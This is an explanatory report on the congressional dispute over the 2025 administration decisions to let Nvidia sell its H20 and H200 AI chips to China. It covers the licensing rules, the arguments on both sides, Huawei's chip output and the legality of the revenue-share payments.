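# The House Foreign Affairs Committee and Nvidia's H20 and H200 Sales to China

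## What did the administration decide, and what say does the committee have?

In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration twice allowed the American company Nvidia, which dominates the market for artificial intelligence (AI) chips, to sell chips that US export controls had kept out of China. In the summer it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip the company had made less powerful so that it could sell it in China, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 percent. Members of both parties in Congress objected, including members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls. The committee can question officials, obtain licence records and write bills, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, decides who gets a licence.

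### The two chips

Nvidia's data-centre chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at the same time. The core computation in AI is multiplying matrices, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, and GPUs do this much more efficiently than ordinary processors. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that two properties of a chip matter most to an AI developer: the number of calculations it can complete per second, and its memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which data can move on and off the chip. Training a new model takes a lot of both, while running a finished model (inference) often depends more on bandwidth.

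Nvidia made the H20 because of the export controls. In October 2022 BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and Nvidia released modified versions for China, the A800 and H800. BIS restricted those too in autumn 2023. Nvidia then announced the H20, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes as an H100 with fewer cores, suited to inference. The H200 is an improved H100 with the same calculating speed but more and faster memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The H100, H20 and H200 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell.

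The table gives speeds in trillions of calculations per second on 8-bit numbers, a format AI developers commonly use. The H20 figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. The H200's memory and bandwidth come from NVIDIA, and its speed comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The memory figure for the B300, the flagship Blackwell chip, comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China*. The B300's speed is the one Khan and colleagues use for the GB200, a close relative. Its bandwidth is an estimate based on McGuire's finding that the H200 has 20 percent more bandwidth than the B30A, a version planned for China with half the B300's specifications.

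| Chip | Generation | Computing speed (trillion 8-bit calculations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B300 | Blackwell | about 5,000 | up to 288 | about 8 |

The H200 calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but has only a fifth more bandwidth, so the December decision mattered most for training. Khan and colleagues note that the H20 was already competitive on price for some inference work. The H200 is also closer in speed to Nvidia's Blackwell chips than to the H20. The B300, a Blackwell chip, is about two and a half times as fast as the H200 with 8-bit numbers, and its lead grows with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot process directly. Khan and colleagues put the H200's training performance per dollar at about 70 percent of the B300's. When they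 wrote, in December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips.

### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president authority to control exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS runs the system and keeps a list of controlled items. Whether a company needs a licence to export an item on the list depends on why the item is controlled and where it is going. If it does, the company files an application, BIS and other agencies review it, and the government approves or refuses the sale.

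BIS also publishes the standard that its officials apply. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start by assuming they will refuse, and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. Some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), but BIS made clear in October 2023 that officials could still consider and approve individual applications. Under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application on its facts without that presumption, though they can still refuse it.

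The choice of standard affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved the H200 from the first standard to the second, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

### From the H20 stop to the H200 approval

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and sales stopped. In July the administration said it would approve licences for the H20 and for the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts. The US and China were negotiating over tariffs at the time. That month BIS also dropped its licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for US firms.

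Under terms made public in August, Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of what they earned from selling the two chips in China. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 percent.

China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20, and officials urged Chinese companies to avoid it. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get stronger chips, since China cannot make enough of its own. In the autumn Trump declined to let Nvidia sell the B30A, which is stronger than the H20. On December 8, 2025, the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which is also stronger.

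This time the government's share was 25 percent, and Trump said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the announcement left unclear what the 25 percent was a percentage of. The White House explained that the chips, which are made in Taiwan, would pass through the United States for a security review, and that the government would collect its share as an import tariff when they arrived. Trump imposed that tariff on January 14, 2026, and its legal basis is in dispute.

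### The January 2026 rule

BIS issued the licensing half of the arrangement a day later, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). ECRA exempts such rules from the usual public comment period, and this one took effect immediately, so companies and members of Congress had no formal chance to respond before it did.

The rule replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second and "total processing performance" under 21,000. The second measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200's total is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832, the same figure that the South China Morning Post reports from Bernstein Research. The H200 therefore qualifies, with about a quarter of the limit to spare. Blackwell chips do not qualify. Even the B30A's total would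 be about 30,000 if it has half the B300's 4-bit speed.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They count as uncontrolled a chip that still needs a licence, and their estimate compares single chips without accounting for how many China can buy. Still, the gap clearly narrows, and the size of the drop almost exactly matches the H200's advantage over the H20.

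To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet these conditions:

- Exports of a chip to China and Macau can be no more than half of the volume shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS counts by processing performance and goes back to the chip's first US shipments, so a product that has sold for years in the United States starts with a large allowance.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm, before export, that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch.
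- The exporter must show that US supply is adequate. The sale cannot delay any US customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for US users.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea.
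- The chips cannot go to military or military-intelligence users, or to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

An application without the required certification is still reviewed under a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies to sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, so a Chinese cloud firm can seek H200s under the new standard for a data centre in Shanghai, but not for one in Malaysia.

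Some of the conditions are much easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and Nvidia's US shipments are recorded. It is much harder to establish what happens to a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of what exporters certify, but in September 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that the bureau had faced difficulties inspecting licensed buyers in China. The bans on military use and unauthorised remote access therefore depend heavily on the honesty of the buyer and the seller.

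Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the rule in a bureau press release, arguing that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. The committee later took up the question of how many chips the bureau had gone on to approve.

### What the committee can do

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, has chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee since January 2025. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, is its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The committee's *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) assign the full committee oversight and legislation on ECRA, including licensing policy for dual-use technology. This covers the Commerce Department's role in export controls, including the work of BIS.

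Two of the committee's three main ways to use that authority are hearings and subpoenas. It can issue subpoenas if a majority of its members are present to authorise them. One of its subcommittees, under Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, called a hearing for June 12, 2025, titled *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget: Export Controls and the AI Arms Race*. That was two months after the H20 stop and a month before the reversal.

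The committee can also demand licence information. ECRA requires the Commerce Department to give such records to a committee with jurisdiction when the chair or the ranking member asks, so Meeks can make a request without Mast's agreement. In February 2023 the committee used licence data against BIS, announcing that the bureau had approved more than $23 billion in technology licences to blacklisted companies. A law passed in 2025 requires BIS to report to Congress each year on its licensing and its checks on buyers.

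The committee can also write bills, though its chair, Mast, has most of the control over that process. He sets the date and agenda of each markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full House. A majority of members can ask for an extra meeting, but Democrats can't do so alone. The encyclopedia entry *United States House Committee on Foreign Affairs* lists 27 Republicans and 23 Democrats, so if everyone voted, the Democrats would need three Republicans to join them to win a vote.

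The committee does not vote on licences. Congress gave that decision to the executive branch in ECRA, so BIS can approve a shipment of H200s even if every committee member objects. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would change this. Until such a bill becomes law, Congress can stop a sale only by passing other legislation, which Trump could veto. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

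The House Select Committee on China, chaired by John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In April 2025 it published a report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the evasion of US chip controls. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then its senior Democrat, told Semafor that summer that controls were "absolutely necessary" even for chips like the H20. But the Select Committee does not write export-control law, so another committee has to turn its findings into a bill.

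In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls, although the usual counterpart of House Foreign Affairs is the Foreign Relations Committee. Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the Banking Committee, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts is its senior Democrat. A chip bill that passes Mast's committee and the House would ordinarily go to the Banking Committee next.

Well before Mast became chair, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued in a report on BIS that the United States could not rely only on innovating faster and staying "a generation or two ahead" of China, but also had to deny and delay China's access to critical technology. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, the chip was one generation behind Nvidia's best.

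## Why did members of both parties object, and how did Nvidia and David Sacks answer?

Members of both parties objected to the H20 decision in July 2025, before the 15 percent payment became public. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on July 18, mostly about what the chip could do for China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, sent Lutnick a joint letter on July 27 asking why the administration had changed its mind.

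### Export controls in the trade talks

Meeks had asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, at the Foreign Affairs hearing of June 12, 2025, whether he had approved any export controls to gain leverage in the trade negotiations. Kessler denied it and testified that BIS imposed controls to promote national security and foreign policy. But a month later two cabinet members linked the H20 to the trade talks. Lutnick told a reporter that the administration had put the chips in the trade deals "with the magnets", meaning China's rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip that we used" in talks in Geneva and London.

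Meeks and Krishnamoorthi quoted all three men in the July 27 letter and wrote that Lutnick and Bessent had contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

The contradiction is weaker than they suggested. Meeks had asked why BIS imposed controls, and Lutnick was talking about lifting one. BIS could have restricted the H20 in April for security reasons, and the White House could have traded the restriction away in July. Bessent came closer to contradicting Kessler, but he didn't say the government had created the control to bargain with it.

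Meeks and Krishnamoorthi argued that the decision was wrong whether or not the H20 was dangerous. If the chip was dangerous enough to stop in April, the administration was now letting China have it. If it wasn't, the administration had shut a major American company out of a market for the sake of tariff talks. Either way, they said, other governments would conclude that US security controls were negotiable, and allies would have less reason to adopt matching ones. The two Democrats also cited a New York Times report that Trump had made the decision by the end of an hour-long meeting with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. They took this as a sign that he had not consulted the departments that normally review such a change.

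Bessent argued that each country had things the other wanted, and that the United States had come out in a good position. The Democrats thought China had won, because the Trump administration should have foreseen China's mineral restrictions. Jon Finer, who was President Joe Biden's principal deputy national security adviser, wrote in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026) that the Biden administration refused to make such trades. He recalled that Chinese officials had gradually moved technology restrictions to the top of their list of grievances, alongside Taiwan, and he took that as evidence that the controls were working. China's growing concern about the controls also helps explain why they were so useful to Bessent.

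### What China could gain from the chips

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told CNBC that the United States should not sell China its best chips, but he described the H20 as a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

In his July letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published, Moolenaar argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips China could mass-produce itself, rather than with other American chips. By that standard the H20 was strong, especially in the fast memory that matters for running trained models. Kessler had estimated in June that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. Moolenaar said US companies would deploy more than 14 million AI chips that year.

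He also wrote that the H20 had directly enabled DeepSeek to develop its reasoning model R1. Tencent had reportedly trained a large model on H20s, he wrote, almost certainly using clusters big enough to count as supercomputers under US rules. Such a cluster would take about 4,550 H20s. The Tencent example is partly an inference from the model's size.

Moolenaar proposed a limit slightly above the best chips China could make, rather than a total ban. The limit would rise as Huawei improved, so Nvidia could keep selling chips a little better than Huawei's and Chinese companies would still have a reason to buy American. But the rule would depend on an accurate estimate of what Huawei could make, and by December Moolenaar and the White House disagreed about Huawei's capabilities.

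Nvidia rejected the military argument. Replying to a similar letter from Democratic senators, a company representative said that the H20 "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the government had full visibility over every sale (Combs, *Nvidia to 'follow the rules'*). The first claim is hard to defend because the H20 is a general-purpose chip. The government may have had full visibility over sales, but not over what happened to the chips afterwards, given BIS's trouble inspecting Chinese buyers.

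When Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, Meeks called the decision "a unilateral concession to China" that would speed up its AI industry, according to IANS's *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry*. He also said that it "reeks of corruption" because Huang had lobbied the administration for months. Krishnamoorthi called it a profound national security mistake. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told Fox News that he worried about American technology falling into the wrong hands and hoped the administration had found a way to prevent it.

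On January 12, 2026, Meeks wrote to Lutnick again, this time with Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, the vice ranking member of the Foreign Affairs Committee. They noted that Trump had approved H200 sales a few hours after the Justice Department announced, on December 8, that it had broken up a network smuggling Nvidia chips, including H200s, to China (Office of Rep. Gabe Amo, *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In that announcement, the department called keeping such chips out of China a national security imperative. Amo and Meeks also called the 25 percent payment "likely illegal".

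### The case for selling

Sacks and Nvidia shared their critics' goal of a lasting American lead in AI but disagreed about how to achieve it. They argued that Chinese companies will build AI whatever Washington does, but that US policy can influence whose chips they use. A ban would give Huawei a huge home market with no American competition. Huawei could spend the revenue on better chips and more production, while Chinese programmers got used to writing software for its hardware. In time it could offer the rest of the world an alternative to Nvidia. If Nvidia can sell in China, Huawei has to compete with a better product, and Chinese programmers keep using American technology.

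In July 2025, Sacks said, "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," Combs reported. He also argued that strict export rules had alienated American allies. Nvidia focused more on developers. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company wanted "to win the support of every developer" and that America's AI technology could become the world's standard if American companies competed globally, according to Capital Brief. Nvidia also had a financial stake in the Chinese market, which Huang valued at $50 billion for 2025 and thought could grow by half the next year, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia sees chances of bringing Blackwell AI chips to China* (2025).

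Some people outside Nvidia and the White House agreed with part of this argument. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2025) that the controls had left "a big market void" for a Chinese competitor and that Huawei was catching up rapidly. Sacks put the American lead at one to two years in chips and about six months in generative AI, according to the Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal*. If those figures are right, a ban gains the United States relatively little time, and a Chinese chip industry with a captive market could outlast the ban.

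Lutnick put it more bluntly, saying the aim was to get China "addicted" to American technology. *EMERGENCY POD*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, questioned how dependent China would be willing to become.

The White House chose the H200 partly because officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to produce "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Both claims come from a Bloomberg report that Moolenaar quoted when he questioned them.

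### Moolenaar and Pottinger on Huawei

Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick again on December 12, 2025 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He accepted that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could outperform Nvidia's system, but pointed out that it needed more than five times as many chips to do so. China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, so Huawei was using up the scarcer resource. Moolenaar thought officials should instead compare countries' total computing power, and he put the American share of the world total at about 75 percent.

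Moolenaar also doubted the production forecast. The analysis firm TechInsights had found that critical parts of the 910C came from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company before the Commerce Department cracked down. Huawei's 910C sales were therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories could make by themselves, and Moolenaar thought it "far from clear" that they could make the chip at scale, or at all. He asked for a briefing on the evidence by January 15, 2026.

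Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, rejected the hope that chip sales would make China dependent on Nvidia. In testimony to the Foreign Affairs Committee (Pottinger, 2026, in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*), he quoted Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had said days earlier that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better" and eventually to take the lead. He added that Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. He said it would be "pure fantasy" to expect Chinese leaders to write off that investment to depend on Nvidia.

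Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, accused the industry of contradicting itself by arguing sometimes that American technology could become permanently dominant in China, and sometimes that China was catching up so fast that American companies should profit while they could. The two claims can both be true, since a rival may be close enough to threaten Nvidia but still weak enough for Nvidia to undercut. If Huawei can make millions of comparable chips, H200 sales add fairly little to China's computing power, and competing for the market makes sense. Otherwise, the sales add a lot, and the threat to Nvidia is further off. The case for selling therefore depends heavily on the production forecast that Moolenaar questioned.

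### The hearing of January 14, 2026

The day after BIS announced its new rule, Pottinger, Finer and Cass told the Foreign Affairs Committee that they opposed the sales. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, said in his opening remarks that Nvidia's chips were so good that China would likely overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell them there freely (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). He claimed, without giving a source, that Chinese factories were lucky if 30 of every 100 advanced chips they tried to make worked. He argued that Congress should review sales of advanced chips as it reviews sales of missiles and fighter jets, and said this was the purpose of his AI OVERWATCH Act.

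Pottinger mainly argued that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, from nuclear weapons to cyber warfare and drones, and he urged Congress to reverse the decision. Finer said China could produce only about 1 to 3 percent as much computing power as the United States and its allies, as MeriTalk reported, and that he saw no good reason to help it fill the gap. He also thought the new rule would give the Commerce Department much more work while relying on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their customers, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

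Cass read from the administration's own AI Action Plan, which called for denying foreign adversaries access to advanced computing power. He also warned that Nvidia was already struggling to meet demand, so selling chips to China could leave fewer for American buyers. Asked whether restrictions would only push China to develop its own chips, Cass replied that Huawei might make a couple of hundred thousand chips a year that matched some American ones, while the United States could make millions, Medill on the Hill reported.

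Democrats on the committee attacked the decision. Amo compared it to giving an opponent "our coordinates in the middle of a battle". Brad Sherman of California asked whether the United States would sell China F-35 fighter jets for a 15 percent cut, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Jim Costa, also of California, said that the rule's ban on military use "rings hollow" because China deliberately blends its civilian and military industries. Pottinger agreed that the ban would be very hard, if not impossible, to enforce.

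Republicans on the committee were more careful. Michael McCaul of Texas said the United States could not sell "military-grade AI technology" to China, but did not mention the H200. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that Bill Huizenga of Michigan said he appreciated the BIS rule and would watch how the bureau enforced it. Mast answered several of the Democrats' criticisms by pointing to the rule's conditions on military users and remote access.

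The administration defended the sales the same day at a separate hearing before the House Science Committee. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and said Blackwell and the coming Rubin line would stay out of China. He also pointed to the rule's cap on volume and said Chinese companies could not use H200s abroad to compete with American cloud companies. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* covers both hearings.

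Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked about uses such as nuclear weapons design. Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do that work. That may well be true, but his reply didn't address quantity, the critics' main concern. The cap still allows large sales because it counts past US shipments. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, supported the policy at that hearing. He was glad China could buy the chips because it would help American technology remain the standard.

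Nvidia was also pleased, saying in a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner that sales to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department struck "a thoughtful balance" and would support American jobs.

### Mast's change of position

Mast at first defended the White House. When Fox News asked him in December 2025 to describe the White House's reasoning for the H200 decision, he answered, "Dominate." He said the plan would increase American market share and widen the country's lead in chips, coding and cloud computing, and he warned against tying up the chip industry in the kind of process that delays arms sales for years. Mast said he could not share details of the strategy, which Kessler had explained to him privately, but he asked Kessler to brief other members, starting with the heads of subcommittees.

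On December 19 Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Sacks later pushed back against it. At first Mast's public concern was mainly China's military. In February 2026 he said, "We want to get to the point of no Chinese military end-users," according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). That goal still allowed chip sales to Chinese companies without military ties, if BIS could identify such companies.

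By May he no longer seemed to think it could. That month Reuters reported that the administration had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In remarks at the Center for a New American Security, Mast named all three, along with Baidu, as companies that blend civilian and military work. He compared chip sales to selling China F-35s, much as Sherman had in January, and said that helping some American companies win in China might make the United States "a loser", according to The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make* (2026). In June he told an audience at the Hudson Institute that the United States could extend its lead by keeping its AI chips from China, according to the Office of Sen. Banks (2026).

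### Huawei's output and Chinese demand in 2026

Sacks began to doubt the plan within a week of Trump's announcement. On December 12, 2025, the day Moolenaar sent his second letter, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips" because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors, as Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported. In January Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and Beijing told technology companies to buy them only if absolutely necessary. A Commerce Department official told the Foreign Affairs Committee in late February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. In July Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

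These claims are the easiest in the dispute to check, and they mostly support Pottinger and Finer, who had said China would keep pushing for independence even when it could buy better chips. So few H200s had arrived that they cannot yet have done much for China's military.

Huang says permission came too late. Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, he said in an Associated Press interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), but by the time he won the reprieve, Beijing had switched to promoting Chinese chips. Nobody can test whether uninterrupted sales would have prevented this. Still, China launched Made in China 2025 and began its chip subsidies years before the United States restricted Nvidia's AI chips in 2022, so the controls did not start its drive for self-sufficiency, although they may have sped it up.

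The evidence on Huawei is more mixed. Its Ascend 910C had sold out in China by August 2026, but Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026). That fits Moolenaar's view that China cannot make enough good chips, but selling out does not show how many Huawei made, or whether it came near the "few million" the White House expected. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due on the market in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

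Market share in China has shifted much as Sacks feared. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, although Huawei acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share is hard to collect. Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90 percent of the country's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But Huawei's lead doesn't show that it makes enough chips to meet Chinese demand, because Nvidia has largely left the market.

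## Is it lawful to charge for permission to export?

Critics accept that BIS may grant or refuse an export licence, but object that it may not legally charge for one. They argued that the 15 percent share of H20 revenue violated the constitutional ban on export taxes and ECRA's ban on licence fees, and that even without those bans only Congress could have imposed it. For the H200 the administration used an import tariff instead, which is easier to defend in some ways but makes the constitutional ban apply more clearly to the chips.

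### The ban on export taxes

The Export Clause, in Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution, forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". In the 1990s the Supreme Court took up two Export Clause cases, and the government lost both. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who has studied the clause's history, told Fortune that the Court had gone about 70 years without hearing such a case before then.

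The earlier case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996). IBM shipped products it made in the United States to its foreign subsidiaries and insured some of the shipments with foreign insurers, and a federal tax applied to the premiums. The government argued that the Export Clause allowed the tax because it did not single out exports. The Court disagreed by six votes to two, holding that the clause bars even general federal taxes on goods in export transit.

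Congress can still tax goods before they begin their journey abroad. The Court cited an old case in which it had upheld a tax on cheese made under contract for export, because the same tax applied to cheese for sale at home. But it also repeated a statement from 1886 that the clause forbids duties imposed on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation".

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). Shippers had to pay 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo towards the upkeep of harbours. The government called this a user fee, meaning a payment for a service, and the Court agreed that the Export Clause allows such fees. But a fee has to match the service fairly closely, and the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how much it uses a harbour. The justices unanimously struck down the charge on exports. They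 said courts must look at "things rather than names", so the government could not save a tax by calling it a fee.

The 15 percent share looks much more like the harbour charge than like a fee for a service. It rises with the value of the chips, although an order twice as large does not take BIS twice as much work. The rate is also 120 times the harbour rate. Jensen told Fortune that he could not see how anyone could call it a user fee.

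### The ban on licence fees and the power to tax

ECRA, which Congress passed in 2018, during Trump's first term, has its own rule on fees. Under section 4815(c) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The government could argue that the 15 percent is not a fee for considering an application, because it would fall due on sales, after BIS had finished with the application. Trump made that argument harder to defend when he told reporters he had asked Jensen Huang to "pay us as a country something because I'm giving you a release".

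The remaining objection is that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. In *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, the lawyer Vivian Dong (2026) cites *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, a Supreme Court case that separated fees that cover the cost of a particular service from charges that raise general revenue. An agency may collect service fees if Congress has authorised it to, but a charge that raises general revenue is a tax, and Congress never passed a tax on H20 sales.

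### Who objected in Congress

John Moolenaar raised the issue in August 2025, within days of the announcement. He said there were "questions about the legal basis" for taking a cut, Axios reported, and warned against giving the government a financial reason to approve sales. He did not say which law he thought the payment might break.

On September 11, fifteen Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives made the legal case against the arrangement in detail in a letter to Trump. Linda Sánchez of California signed first. All fifteen sat on the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, and one, Brad Schneider of Illinois, also sat on Foreign Affairs. They cited the Export Clause, the IBM case and the ECRA fee ban, and called the arrangement a "mafia-style shake-down". They asked Trump to reverse it and to send senior officials to explain its legal basis. They did not make the separate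 argument that only Congress can tax.

Gregory Meeks did not sign it. His clearest statement on the payments came in January 2026, when he and Gabe Amo called them "likely illegal" in a letter. The committee's Republicans said little about the payments. Their reported remarks on the H200 that January were about military technology and the licensing rule.

### Defences of the 15 percent share

Clark Packard, a trade researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, disliked the deal but thought it was probably legal. He explained why in Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales*.

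Packard argued that the Export Clause restrains Congress, whereas the president had imposed this charge. The clause does not mention Congress, though the Supreme Court has described it as a limit on congressional power. Even if Packard is right, the president has no taxing power of his own. Packard acknowledged that the deal raised a more basic problem about the separation of powers.

He also relied on *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918), in which the Supreme Court let the government tax an exporter's income. But that general income tax treated export earnings like any other income, while the H20 deal took a share of revenue from particular chips sold to one country. A lawyer who was suing the administration over its other tariffs made this point in a reply that the Cato Institute published.

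Packard's best argument was that TSMC makes the H20 mainly in Taiwan, so the chips can travel to China without entering an American state. Dong accepts that some cases limit the Export Clause to goods leaving US soil and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. A court could therefore reject the Export Clause challenge to the 15 percent share. It would still have to address the objections based on the fee ban and the power to tax, which do not depend on where the chips ship from.

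Another possible defence is that Nvidia agreed to pay. The Tax Policy Center reported that Trump and Huang settled on 15 percent on August 6, 2025, and that the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. It doubted that the payment was voluntary if Nvidia could not get a licence without it. The lawyer writing for Cato pointed out that, by the same reasoning, the government could demand extra taxes in return for defending a city against attack and call it a deal.

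Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Fortune that an export ban works like an infinitely high tax, which makes the 15 percent charge the milder measure. That is reasonable as economics, but the Constitution allows Congress to ban exports and forbids it to tax them, so a charge is not legal just because it is milder than a ban.

### Whether Nvidia paid the 15 percent

Nvidia avoided the legal argument in public. It told Fortune that it follows the rules the government sets for its sales abroad and hopes those rules will let America compete in China.

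Nvidia was more direct with investors. In August 2025, finance chief Colette Kress said officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. The company warned in a filing soon afterwards that a request for the money could lead to litigation (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also stated in the filing, quoted by Capital Brief, that it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences.

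By November 2025 Nvidia had earned about $50 million from licensed H20 sales. Officials now expected "15% or more" of the revenue, but there was still no regulation. Fifteen percent of $50 million is $7.5 million, far less than the $2 billion one Wall Street firm had predicted. Nvidia did not say whether it had paid any of the money.

The administration could argue that there was nothing to challenge because it had never formally imposed the charge. That would probably make a lawsuit harder, since a court would want to see a demand or a payment, but it does not give the charge the legal authority it lacked.

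### From a revenue share to an import tariff

For the H200, the administration switched to an import duty, which the Export Clause does not forbid. *AI Chips for China*, from heise online, described the security review in the United States as a loophole meant to make that duty possible.

Trump imposed the duty in a proclamation on January 14, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. His stated reason was that the United States fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

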